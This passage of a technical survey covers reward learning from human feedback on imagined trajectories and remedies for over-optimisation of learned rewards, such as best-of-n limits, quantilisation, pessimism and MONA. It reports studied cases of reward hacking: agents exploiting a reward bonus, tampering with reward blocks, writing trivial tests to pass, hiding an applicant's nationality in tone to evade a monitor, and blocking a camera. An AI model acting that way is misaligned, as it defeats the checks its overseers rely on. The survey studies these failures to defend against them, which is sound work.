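In one experiment, a good step scored 1, a neutral step 0 and an unsafe step −10. A step with an 80% chance of being good and a 20% chance of being unsafe then has an expected score of 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, so the planner stands still instead. The score also depends on the next state s′, as it must in the shut-door example.

Ideally, the program would ask the question whose answer most improves the agent. Finding that question is infeasible because it requires considering all possible trajectories and the best policy for each updated reward model. ReQueST instead generates four trajectories per round, each using a simpler objective J.

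| Trajectory | What the program maximises | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | Disagreement between the networks | Get labels that are likely to change the reward model |
| High-reward | Total predicted reward | Find behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores highly |
| Low-reward | Total predicted reward with the sign reversed | Collect examples of unsafe states, which are rare in ordinary data |
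| Novel | Distance from the trajectories labelled so far | Cover the range of possible behaviour |

For a single step, the program measures how far each of the m networks diverges from their mean and takes the average:

$$\text{disagreement} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{c} p_i(c)\,\ln\frac{p_i(c)}{\bar{p}(c)}$$

The objective for a whole trajectory is the average of this number over its steps.

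Suppose one network assigns probability 1 to a step being unsafe, and another assigns probability 1 to it being neutral. Each prediction diverges from their mean by ln 2, or about 0.69, and a label would show which is right. If both networks instead assign probability 0.5 to each option, the mean is the same but the disagreement is 0, and the step may be ambiguous.

An optimiser that pursued these objectives alone could produce trajectories that make no sense. ReQueST therefore adds a term for realism:

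$$\tau_{\text{query}} = \arg\max_{\tau}\; J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

Here p(τ) is the likelihood of the trajectory according to the learned models. Its logarithm is strongly negative for unlikely trajectories, so a larger λ keeps the questions closer to realistic behaviour. With λ = 0, the optimiser can place the agent anywhere, even in states it couldn't reach. Reddy and colleagues write λ = ∞ for a version in which every next state must be the one the world model predicts.

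The main safety result comes from a simple navigation task. A point moves across a square that contains a goal and a trap. During training, the point starts in the lower left corner, far from the trap. In the test, it starts in the upper right corner and has to get around the trap to reach the goal. A program with access to the true reward simulated the user.

Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two alternatives that used the same kind of label and the same planner, but in which people labelled only behaviour the agent had carried out in the training environment. In one, the agent followed the current reward model, and in the other it acted at random. Neither reward model learned to recognise any unsafe states. Their agents got caught in the trap in 75% of test runs and never completed the task. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap.

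The high-reward questions also exposed a mistake in the reward model before the agent could act on it. A few initial demonstrations led up and to the right, from a neutral area into the goal. The reward model extrapolated that going further in that direction was good, so the first high-reward trajectories ended in the upper right corner. The simulated user labelled them neutral, which corrected the mistake.

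This experiment isolates the effect of the questions' source well, but it is weak evidence for learned world models. The researchers wrote the dynamics by hand, and each question consisted of a single transition, with λ = 0. The point could move at most a hundredth of the square's width per step, but a question could place it directly in the trap, so the simulated user was in effect labelling locations.

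The advantage also depended on the change of starting point. When the researchers tested the agents from the training position, ReQueST did about as well as the alternatives or worse. Its advantage likewise depended on a difference between training and test in an experiment with handwritten digits, where the training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the test environment only 0 to 4. ReQueST could ask about the missing digits because its image generator was trained on all ten.

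The Car Racing video game was a better test. ReQueST learned a world model from images, and the training and test environments were the same. It still beat both alternatives, mainly because their questions were repetitive and rarely showed the car off the road. Realism mattered much more here. Even with a high λ, the optimised trajectories were impossible to understand until the researchers started each one from a recorded state and changed how the program represented the transitions. The strictest setting, λ = ∞, worked best.

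The value of each type of question also varied by task. In Car Racing, leaving out the low-reward trajectories did the most harm, while in navigation only the uncertain ones were essential. Composing questions also required fewer labels than drawing random trajectories from the same learned models, so the benefit did not come only from having a simulator.

ReQueST moves the danger to the first stage, because random exploration can lead to unsafe states. Reddy and colleagues answer that one world model can serve any number of later tasks, so the exploration doesn't have to be repeated for each one. They also suggest training the model on safe demonstrations by experts or on records of past failures.

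### Reusing the planner's plans

ReQueST runs a separate optimisation for every question. Liu and colleagues' system, MoP-RL (model-based preference-based reinforcement learning), avoids this because its planner uses the cross-entropy method, which already generates many different imagined futures. MoP-RL can use these as questions without extra computation to generate them.

At one random moment in each episode, MoP-RL saves some of the imagined trajectories from every round of the planner's search. It keeps some of the best-scoring trajectories from the last round and some rejected ones from earlier rounds. Those from the last round show what the current reward model scores highly and give the person a chance to correct it, but they alone would often be too similar to compare.

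MoP-RL then selects the pairs whose answers should be most informative:

$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[H(\text{answer} \mid r)\big]$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and r ranges over several reward networks. The value is high when each network predicts a clear winner but different networks predict different winners. In MoP-RL the person makes one choice per pair, whereas in ReQueST they label every step. MoP-RL also plans with the reward model throughout training, so the questions change as the agent improves.

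A few imperfect demonstrations can be used to pretrain the reward model. MoP-RL trains a policy to copy them, then runs that policy inside the world model with different amounts of random action. It ranks trajectories with less randomness higher, on the assumption that they are better, which produces preference pairs without asking anyone or moving the robot.

The baseline was PEBBLE, the model-free method to which Metcalf and colleagues added their dynamics-aware reward. PEBBLE first explores without a reward, then learns a reward model from comparisons and relabels its stored experience when the reward model changes. In each task, both methods received the same number of preferences from a program that made no mistakes and skipped close comparisons.

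The table counts every run in the environment, including those before preference learning began. The totals are sums of the reported figures.

| Task | Method | Runs before | Runs during | Total | Result |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Maze, coordinates | PEBBLE | 150 | 200 | 350 | 100% success |
| Maze, coordinates | MoP-RL | 1,000 | 30 | 1,030 | 100% success |
| Maze, coordinates | MoP-RL, 2 demonstrations | 1,000 | 18 | 1,018 | 100% success |
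| Maze, images | PEBBLE | 5,000 | 3,300 | 8,300 | 0% success |
| Maze, images | MoP-RL | 2,000 | 800 | 2,800 | 25% success |
| Maze, images | MoP-RL, 10 demonstrations | 2,000 | 800 | 2,800 | 69% success |
| Scratching an itch | PEBBLE | 150 | 100 | 250 | Reward −46.1 |
| Scratching an itch | MoP-RL | 2,500 | 8 | 2,508 | Reward −26.9 |

Liu and colleagues emphasise the number of runs needed during preference learning, which in the simpler maze was 30 for MoP-RL and 200 for PEBBLE. Over the whole process, however, MoP-RL needed almost three times as many runs as PEBBLE. In the itch-scratching task, where a simulated robot arm must touch the right spot without pressing too hard, MoP-RL used about ten times as many runs as PEBBLE but got a better result.

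MoP-RL needs fewer runs in total than PEBBLE if enough people use the same world model. Suppose each new user of the maze robot needs 30 more runs with MoP-RL but a full 350 with PEBBLE. MoP-RL then needs fewer runs from the fourth user on, with 1,120 against 1,400 at four users. If PEBBLE can reuse its first 150 runs, the two methods are level at five users and MoP-RL needs fewer from the sixth. Liu and colleagues argue for reusing the world model but did not test it, and reuse requires the dynamics to stay the same from one user to the next.

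The early runs might also be less risky than the later ones, for instance if a robot can practise in an empty room before it works near people. But they are not automatically safe, since MoP-RL collected its data with random actions in the simpler maze, and elsewhere with an exploration method that rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states.

In the image-based maze, MoP-RL did better on both measures. However, Liu and colleagues had to adapt PEBBLE to images themselves, and PEBBLE's developers had only tested it on low-dimensional reward learning, which weakens this result. Without demonstrations, MoP-RL also succeeded in only four of its 16 test runs.

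MoP-RL differs from PEBBLE in its agent, its exploration data and the source of its clips. Model-based agents generally need less experience, so MoP-RL might have needed few training runs even if people had judged clips of real behaviour. Liu and colleagues did not test such a version, so the comparison supports the complete system but does not show how much asking about imagined behaviour contributed.

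### Paid explorers in a 3D arena

Neither of these systems had been tested with real people, who might misread a blurry clip. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma et al., 2022) replaced ReQueST's simulated user with paid contractors and its random exploration with human play. The agent had to collect apples in a three-dimensional arena seen in first person. Two apples lay in the open, and a third was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version of the arena, the agent could fall off the edge.

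Twenty contractors each spent eight hours exploring the arena. The researchers told them to visit as many places and try as many movements as possible without falling. The contractors produced about 15,000 trajectories of up to 15 seconds each, which the researchers used to train the world model.

The reward model required another ten person-hours. A contractor watched imagined 50-frame clips and drew a curve under each one to show how well the agent was doing at every moment. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the minimum near the edge. This method, called reward sketching, produces a number for every frame.

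The contractors sketched 500 clips of random behaviour in the first round. For the second round, the researchers optimised 200 clips for the highest or lowest predicted reward, using only two of ReQueST's four objectives. To plan, the finished agent imagined 128 random action sequences of 100 steps each, carried out the first 50 steps of the best one, and repeated the process.

The sketches caused a problem related to the confusion between advantages and rewards, because they recorded how close the agent was to success but the planner added them up as rewards. Standing next to an apple would have scored higher than eating it, since an eaten apple disappears. The researchers hand-coded a bonus of 100 points for whenever the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped. The agent sometimes exploited this by walking up to an apple, turning away sharply, and turning back to do it again.

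The comparison agent was R2D2, a model-free agent trained on the true reward of 1 point per apple and −1 per fall. It learned to eat all three apples, but even in the best case it fell off the edge more than 900 times first. The ReQueST agent ate two apples on average. An agent that moved at random averaged one and fell in about half of its episodes. Depending on the size of the arena, training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than training R2D2.

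All of ReQueST's unsafe events during training were accidents by the contractors. Rahtz and colleagues expect that more careful contractors could bring the number close to zero. The researchers also removed every trajectory with an accident, retrained the world model and collected new sketches. The resulting agent was about as safe as before, so the world model did not need examples of falls. It still had recordings from near the edge, and the contractors had marked those places as dangerous.

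Much of the safety gain probably comes from people exploring in place of the agent. An agent that learned offline from the same recordings, with sketches for some of them, would also have avoided falling during training. Rahtz and colleagues discuss this alternative and expect it to use human feedback less efficiently, but they did not test it. R2D2 had true rewards, while ReQueST had human explorers, detailed feedback and a handwritten bonus. ReQueST's planner also considered only plans to turn first and then go straight ahead.

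A separate experiment tested the type of feedback. When contractors labelled moments as good, neutral or unsafe, as in the original ReQueST, the agent struggled to eat even one apple consistently. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had very few examples of success. The sketches, by contrast, gave the reward model information about every approach to an apple.

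The second version of the arena had walls and two red blocks. The distance between the blocks determined the reward the environment sent to the agent, and touching them counted as unsafe. R2D2 collected hardly any apples and instead pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward high for the rest of the episode. ReQueST was the only method that could do the task, although its agent touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas.

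The difference is striking, but the agents faced different problems. R2D2 received its reward through the blocks and was not penalised for touching them. The ReQueST agent got its reward from a network trained on sketches, in which the contractors had marked the blocks as dangerous. The result shows that training a reward network this way can prevent one kind of tampering if people recognise it in advance.

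Rahtz and colleagues hoped a learned simulator would let developers check an agent before using it. Their world model could not stay accurate for a whole episode, so they chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the actual arena. Developers could not do that where accidents matter. More sketches would probably not have helped much, since performance levelled off after about 250. The world model kept improving with more data, but they suspect its design was the main limitation.

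The approach also assumes that people can explore safely and that danger has visible warning signs. A robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, for example, goes from safe to unsafe almost instantly. The developers might train the world model on plastic cups and hope that it generalises. Collecting data for a helicopter would also be harder than having twenty contractors share the work of walking around an arena, because few people can fly one well enough.

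### Driving in the learned simulator

A more recent system, DROPJ, lets the user create the imagined trajectories. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) present it in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* and test it on Car Racing and on a harder version with potholes and other cars.

1. The program trains a world model on recorded drives.
2. A person drives in the world model with the arrow keys, exploring freely and making some mistakes on purpose.
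3. The program cuts these imagined drives into clips of 20 steps and shows them in pairs. The person says whether each clip is safe and, if both are, which is better.
4. The reward model learns from the answers, and an MPC planner drives the car.

The safety answers, which the researchers call justifications, determine how strongly a preference counts. In the preference loss, μ is the target for the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip. In DROPJ's standard setting, μ is 1 if only the first clip is safe, and 0.75 if both are safe and the person prefers the first. Two unsafe clips count as a tie, with μ = 0.5.

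The loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals μ. For a target of 0.75, this happens when the totals of the two clips differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. For a target of 1, no finite difference reaches this minimum, so training keeps pushing the totals further apart. The reward model therefore learns a moderate preference for good driving and a much stronger one for staying on the road.

Kazantzidis and colleagues present as a theorem the claim that reward models trained with safety justifications prioritise safe behaviour. Their proof shows that when the reward model is undecided, a safety answer corrects it with a strength of 0.5 and an ordinary preference with 0.25. This is a good reason to expect safer driving, but it doesn't guarantee it, because the car's behaviour also depends on the world model, the planner and the clips the person saw.

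One main labeller provided the feedback, and a second repeated part of the work as a check. Kazantzidis and colleagues also tested intermediate versions that change fewer things at a time. The table shows the number of answers and the feedback time used to train the best agent of each kind in ordinary Car Racing.

| Method | Source of the clips | Feedback | Answers | Time |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
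| ReQueST | Optimiser | Label for each step | 3,675 | 102 min |
| DROS | Person driving | Label for each step | 2,205 | 61 min |
| DROP | Person driving | Preference | 500 | 59 min |
| DROPe | Person driving | Preference or tie | 500 | 62 min |
| DROPJ | Person driving | Preference with safety answers | 500 | 66 min |

ReQueST and DROS differ mainly in who creates the clips. DROS scored higher at every number of labels, but the evidence for this difference was fairly weak (p = 0.06, with ten test drives per method). There was no difference in how often the car left the road. The clips from human driving were more varied, with a diversity score of 25.6 against 14.4.

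The saving in waiting time was clearer. ReQueST's optimiser took more than three minutes to compose each 50-step clip, so the person had to wait through about four hours of computation for its best agent. Driving in the simulator took five minutes in total. This gap would shrink with a faster computer and grow with more complex tasks.

Switching from labels to preferences improved the score further. After 20 minutes of feedback, all the preference methods did considerably better than DROS. This comparison isolates the effect of the feedback type less well, because the reward model, clip length and planning horizon also changed. Rahtz and colleagues had also found simple labels inadequate, but they collected more detailed scores instead. The two studies do not show whether sketches or preferences are better.

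The effect of the safety answers is easier to isolate. If both kinds of preference get full weight, DROPJ is effectively the same as DROPe. With the standard weights, DROPJ's car left the road significantly less often than DROP's (p = 0.004) or DROPe's (p = 0.02). It slowed down before turns and covered less ground, so its score was significantly lower than DROPe's. Kazantzidis and colleagues consider DROPJ the better choice for a city centre and the versions without safety answers more suitable for a race.

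They also trained DrQ-v2, a model-free agent, on the true reward. It scored about 2,800 on average, after spending roughly 50,000 training steps on the grass. A DROPJ agent trained on the second labeller's answers scored 2,086 and never left the road in testing. The main labeller's agent did about as well. DrQ-v2 and DROPJ differ in both reward and agent, so the gap in score does not show how much performance DROPJ lost by planning with a learned world model.

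Kazantzidis and colleagues report zero unsafe states during training for all the methods in the table. This count excludes the recorded drives, in which the researchers sometimes left the road deliberately to represent past failures. They drove 600 episodes for ordinary Car Racing and 800 for the full obstacle version. If a recorded drive takes about as long as a simulated one, around 30 seconds, the 600 drives add five hours to DROPJ's 71 minutes of simulated driving and feedback. Training the world model took another ten hours of computation for ordinary Car Racing and 42 hours for the full obstacle version.

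Some of this might be unnecessary. With a world model trained on only 25 drives, the DROPJ car lost little performance and still mostly stayed on the road, even though the model could barely reproduce turns. With ten drives, the car could hardly drive. The harder version with obstacles needed more data.

The two labellers contradicted each other on about 2% of the pairs with an unsafe clip and on 23% of the pairs in which both clips were safe. These rates exclude pairs that either of them skipped. Both skipped 172 of the 600 pairs, partly because the world model had generated impossible images and partly because the situations were ambiguous. Two people are too few to show how the method would work with users who have different ideas of safe driving.

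When the researchers changed 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, DROPJ's score fell only a little and the car stayed on the road, while DROP and DROPe got much worse. DROPJ was much more sensitive to errors about unsafe clips. It could cope when up to about 10% of those answers were wrong, but it broke down above 15%. Giving some answers more weight also makes mistakes in those answers more harmful.

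None of these four teams trained a model-free agent on a reward model learned from imagined clips, though Reddy and colleagues note that any reinforcement-learning algorithm could in principle use their reward model. Training a model-free agent this way would show how much of the benefit comes from asking people about imagined behaviour and how much from the planner. To avoid real accidents, researchers would have to train the agent inside the world model.

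In the obstacle version, the person names the most serious problem in a pair of clips, and each type of problem has its own weight. This lets a developer trade one kind of safety for another. When potholes had a slightly lower weight, the car almost never left the road but hit more potholes. It kept well away from potholes when grass had the slightly lower weight, even if that meant driving on the grass.

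The weights did not always have the intended effect, because one hazard could lead to another. When Kazantzidis and colleagues reduced the weight for collisions, the car also hit more potholes. The labellers' views on potholes had not changed, but other cars were now pushing the car into them.

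## How planning exploits errors in a learned reward

The maze robot can choose a bad plan even if its world model predicts every step perfectly. Its planner looks for the plan with the highest predicted reward, and a plan can score highly because it is good or because the reward model is wrong about it. The more plans the planner compares, the more likely it is to find one that the reward model badly overrates. Researchers call the result over-optimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the outcome people want gets worse.

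Policies trained on a learned reward have the same problem, but developers usually limit it with a penalty for drifting from a reference policy. The training objective for language models is typically

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence D_KL is the average of log(π/π_ref) over π's behaviour. It is 0 if the two policies are identical, and it is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a response that the reference policy would almost never give needs a very high score to become likely.

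Developers can also test a finished policy, which no longer uses the reward model. A planner uses the reward model at every decision, often in situations nobody has tested, and its score doesn't favour familiar behaviour unless developers add a term for it. This difference applies to planners but not to every model-based agent. An agent that trains a policy on imagined trajectories, as DreamerV3 does, could use the same penalty as a model-free agent.

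### The best of 128 random plans

Rahtz and colleagues' apple-collecting agent simulated 128 random plans and carried out the first half of the highest-scoring one. Developers of language models use the same procedure, called best-of-n sampling, when they have a model generate n responses and keep the one that a reward model scores highest. For the planner, the reference distribution is the one its random plans are drawn from.

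To calculate how far the choice departs from chance, let u be the share of random plans that score lower than a given plan. For a random plan, u is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n plans, it has the density nuⁿ⁻¹, which gives a divergence of

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For 128 plans, this is 4.85 − 0.99, or about 3.9 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound, although many papers have treated it as exact. The bound is close to the true divergence when the source rarely produces the same item twice. If there are only two equally likely items, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as the number of samples increases.

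An episode lasted up to 900 steps and the agent replanned every 50, so it planned up to 18 times. The divergences from these rounds add up, which gives a bound of about 69 nats per episode. The true divergence may be much lower, because every plan began with a random number of turning steps, up to 100. About half the plans would therefore only turn during the 50 steps the agent executed, and choosing one of those differs little from choosing at random.

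The size of the divergence from random behavior does not determine how safe the planner is. Random movement sent the agent over the edge in about half the episodes, and the planner was safer because it behaved differently. But even a small divergence can be harmful. If 1% of random plans are of a certain type, a sample of 128 plans includes at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.99¹²⁸, or 72%. If the reward model wrongly ranked this type first, the planner would choose it in 72% of rounds, with a divergence of at most 3.9 nats.

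For very rare accidents, Beirami and colleagues' formula for best-of-n probabilities gives a more useful guarantee: no plan becomes more than n times as likely. If one random plan in a million causes an accident, whatever the situation, a planner with n = 128 picks such a plan in at most 128 of a million rounds, so the chance of picking one during an 18-round episode is at most about 0.23%. The guarantee is much weaker for accidents that take several rounds to set up, because a particular sequence of 18 plans can become up to 128¹⁸ (about 10³⁸) times as likely.

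Stronger search methods also weaken it. If the cross-entropy method kept the highest-scoring tenth of each batch and fitted the sampling distribution for the next batch to those plans perfectly, six batches would narrow the search to the highest-scoring millionth of the original plans.

### When more search makes the outcome worse

Suppose a reward model ranks plans correctly, except that it places 1% of them, which have a true value of 0, above all the others. The true values of the other 99% are spread evenly from 0 to 0.99. If a planner samples n plans at random and chooses the one the reward model ranks highest, the average true value of the chosen plan is 0.99ⁿ⁺¹ × n/(n + 1).

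| Plans compared | Average predicted rank | Average true value | Divergence bound (nats) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 2.4 |
| 128 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 5.9 |

Comparing ten plans works clearly better than picking one at random, but comparing 128 works worse than a random pick. The predicted rank keeps rising as the planner compares more plans, so its own scores don't show the decline.

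Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured such curves for language models. Because human judgements are expensive, a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, took the place of the human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which the researchers used to train and validate smaller reward models. They then optimised a language model's responses against a smaller model and checked the result with the gold model. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold scores followed

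$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's formula from experiments with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, then confirmed it with 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats. Larger reward models had a smaller β and withstood more optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were little better than chance. Robots often learn from fewer comparisons than that, but judging their behaviour may be a simpler task.

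Gao and colleagues explain the two coefficients by different kinds of error. If the predicted reward is the true reward plus independent random noise with the same variance, only half of any predicted gain is real. The true reward still rises with more optimisation, but more slowly than predicted. It falls only if there is another kind of error. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn to score them higher even where extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall, and so most of β, to such failures outside the training data.

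These curves cannot be used to predict the effect of the planner's 69 nats, because KL divergence is not comparable across methods. Reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation, and Gao and colleagues warn against using it to compare methods. Their experiments also used no human judgements beyond those used to train the gold model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in DPO-type methods, which have no separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. The effect of the amount of preference data is less clear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied this amount but found no explicit law.

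Recent work has turned to over-optimisation at run time, which is closer to planning. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that the average true reward changes direction at most once as n increases in best-of-n. The true reward may keep rising with more search, but if it has risen and then started to fall, it will not recover. The proof assumes that true reward depends only on the predicted score, so it applies to one decision at a time, and a planner may have a different turning point in every situation.

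*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the same pattern on a task with checkable answers. The accuracy of best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell as the number of responses increased.

### Staying close to a trusted source of plans

A planner can also have a divergence penalty. Soft best-of-n picks one of the n plans at random, with probability proportional to e^(λr), where r is the plan's score. With λ = 0, all plans are equally likely, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. In the blind-spot example, with the predicted rank as the score and very many candidates, λ = 11 gives an average true value of about 0.81, about the same as ordinary best-of-n with ten plans.

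Khalaf and colleagues also propose drawing n from a Poisson distribution. For evenly distributed scores, this method's divergence is within 0.007 nats of the smallest possible for the same predicted reward, and the method has only one setting to tune. Their algorithm HedgeTune finds the best setting for each of these methods, but it needs examples with known true rewards. To use it on a planner, developers would need to know the true rewards of some of its plans, including some of the overrated ones.

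A penalty limits how far the planner goes but does not correct the reward model. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and gave no better true reward at a given divergence, although they warn that this may depend on their settings. The limit is also restrictive for an agent that plans repeatedly. To keep the total divergence over an episode within 5.9 nats, the bound for a single best-of-1,000 choice, Rahtz and colleagues' agent would be able to compare only two plans in each of its 18 rounds.

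The choice of reference matters as well. Keeping the apple-collecting agent close to random movement would leave it at risk of falling off the edge. A policy that copies people would be a better source of plans, and the contractors' 15,000 recordings could have been used to train one.

Quantilisation, an idea of Jessica Taylor's, uses such a source in a different way. The agent picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of a base distribution P. According to the definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), the resulting probability of any plan x is at most P(x)/q. This gives a guarantee for any kind of harm that is never negative:

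$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[\text{harm}] \le \frac{1}{q}\, \mathbb{E}_{P}[\text{harm}]$$

A quantiliser with q = 0.1 causes at most ten times the expected harm of the base distribution, however wrong the reward model is. In the blind-spot example, it achieves an average true value of 0.85. Best-of-10 achieves only 0.81, although it also makes no plan more than ten times as likely as under the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilisation to taking a random apple from a large heap containing one rotten apple, whereas a maximiser might select only bad ones.

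The same paper raises the question of where a trusted base distribution would come from. If the base is random movement in the arena, the guarantee is useless, because random movement has a 50% chance of falling and ten times that is more than 100%. With careful human recordings, the guarantee could be meaningful for a single choice. But if the agent quantilises again in every round, the factor for a sequence of 18 plans grows to 10¹⁸. Choosing one plan for the whole episode avoids this, but then the agent can't react to anything unexpected.

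The fraction q also has no obvious correct value. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies quantilisation to agents whose observed reward may be wrong, but developers must set the threshold by hand. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that such uniform limits on optimisation will reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. That seems likely for a planner whose advantage comes from finding plans that people would not have tried.

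### Pessimism about disagreement

Another remedy, pessimism, lowers the scores of plans whose reward is uncertain. Developers can train several reward models and use the lowest score, or subtract a multiple of the spread of the scores from their average. Suppose three reward models give one plan 9, 2 and 1 points and another plan 3 points each. The first plan has the higher average, 4 points against 3, but a planner that uses the lowest score chooses the second, 3 points against 1.

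This works well if the reward models make different mistakes. If two models each have a blind spot that covers 1% of random plans, as in the earlier example, and the blind spots are independent, only one plan in 10,000 lies in both. For a planner that compares 128 plans, taking the lower score then raises the average true value from 0.27 to about 0.97. If both models have the same blind spot, the average stays at 0.27.

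Networks trained on the same comparisons may well make the same errors in situations the comparisons don't cover. If no clip showed a stairwell, every network might treat it as ordinary floor. Zhan and colleagues' offline algorithm, which is also pessimistic, has a similar limitation, since its guarantee depends on how well the data cover the target policy's behaviour.

Some evidence suggests that pessimism helps at run time. On GSM8K, *From Curiosity to Caution*'s pessimistic version of best-of-n kept improving as the number of responses grew, while standard best-of-n got worse. But answers to mathematics problems are a much narrower test than a robot's plans, and pessimism can also reject a good plan because it is new. ReQueST uses disagreement between reward models to choose which trajectories to ask the user about. A planner could combine the two approaches by avoiding uncertain plans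 while acting and asking about them afterwards.

### Short plans and human approval

All these remedies still use the reward model to evaluate long plans. Paul Christiano proposed an alternative in *Approval directed agents*, an essay on Arbital. The agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after long consideration, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Long-term consequences affect its choice only to the extent that the overseer would take them into account.

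Christiano expects such an agent to fail more gently than one that pursues a wrong goal. If the overseer rates carelessly, the agent will behave carelessly, but it has no reason to pursue a distorted version of the overseer's aims. The drawback is that an action must look good to both the agent and the overseer, so the less capable of the two limits the quality of the decisions.

The ratings also need to reflect how bad a mistake would be. In Christiano's example, the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and all others 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent takes the risk. The overseer can prevent this by giving a large penalty for driving onto a collapsing bridge and a small one for unnecessary caution.

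Christiano's Arbital essay *Learn policies or goals?* addresses the objection that approval is much harder to learn than cause and effect because data on approval are scarce. It answers that the agent can predict approval from a world model and its guesses about people's goals, and needs only a few ratings to confirm the connection. His *Abstract approval-direction*, also on Arbital, raises the more serious concern that if the agent selects actions for the rating they will get, merely looking at those actions might distort the overseer's judgement. A network that predicts approval is also a learned reward, and a planner that compares enough actions can find the network's errors.

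Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this idea into a training method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent chooses the action with the highest sum of two rewards:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \left[ r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \right]$$

Here r^I is the immediate reward, and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Later rewards do not affect the choice, so the agent has no incentive to set up an exploit that yields reward several steps later, even if the overseer would never notice it.

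Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. The reward covered the tests' correctness but not their thoroughness. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write trivial tests and poor code that passed them. The MONA agent earned less of the measured reward but wrote code that did better on a separate set of thorough tests. Both agents started with a prompt to act as a bad programmer, which left room for improvement but made the setup quite different from normal training.

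In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and sceptically for an English one. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its results.

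The third environment is the most relevant to planning. An agent in a small grid world gets 1 point for pushing a box into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects this. The agent can score twice by blocking the camera with one box. Farquhar and colleagues computed its behaviour with value iteration, which uses the exact transition rule, so the agent in effect had a perfect world model. When it looked only one step ahead and had good approval ratings, it pushed in a single box as intended. With a long enough horizon, it blocked the camera. When the researchers added noise to the ratings, the agent needed to look further ahead to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, it succeeded at some horizons without blocking the camera.

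For a horizon of M steps, Farquhar and colleagues add up the immediate rewards within the horizon and the approval at its end:

$$\sum_{j=i}^{i+M} \gamma^{j-i}\, r^I(s_j,a_j) + r^A(s_{i+M+1},a_{i+M+1})$$

This has nearly the same form as TD-MPC2's score, but with human approval in place of the learned value function. That replacement matters more than the length of the plan, because a value function trained on long-term rewards can still steer a five-step plan towards the camera.

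MONA also conflicts with asking people about imagined behaviour. In one experiment, a fixed copy of the model made a loan decision from the agent's summary, and the score of that decision determined the summary's approval. The agent again learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the summary's tone, and the copy responded to that tone. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether an action seems good to the overseer, not on its actual or simulated results. Showing the overseer how a plan turns out in an accurate world model would bring back most of the incentives MONA removes. But without such a model, the overseer may approve a plan whose dangers a simulation would have revealed. Imagined clips help with mistakes that people can recognise on sight, while MONA is meant for strategies they might not recognise at all.

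MONA does not prevent exploits that need only one step, such as writing code that contains the expected test answers. Developers therefore have to make each step small enough to judge. Rahtz and colleagues' planner carried out 50 actions before planning again, and a step would probably have to be shorter than that. Farquhar and colleagues also expect the agent to perform worse, since it will not learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. They don't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose exploits developers could still detect and correct.

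### Correcting the reward without retraining the agent

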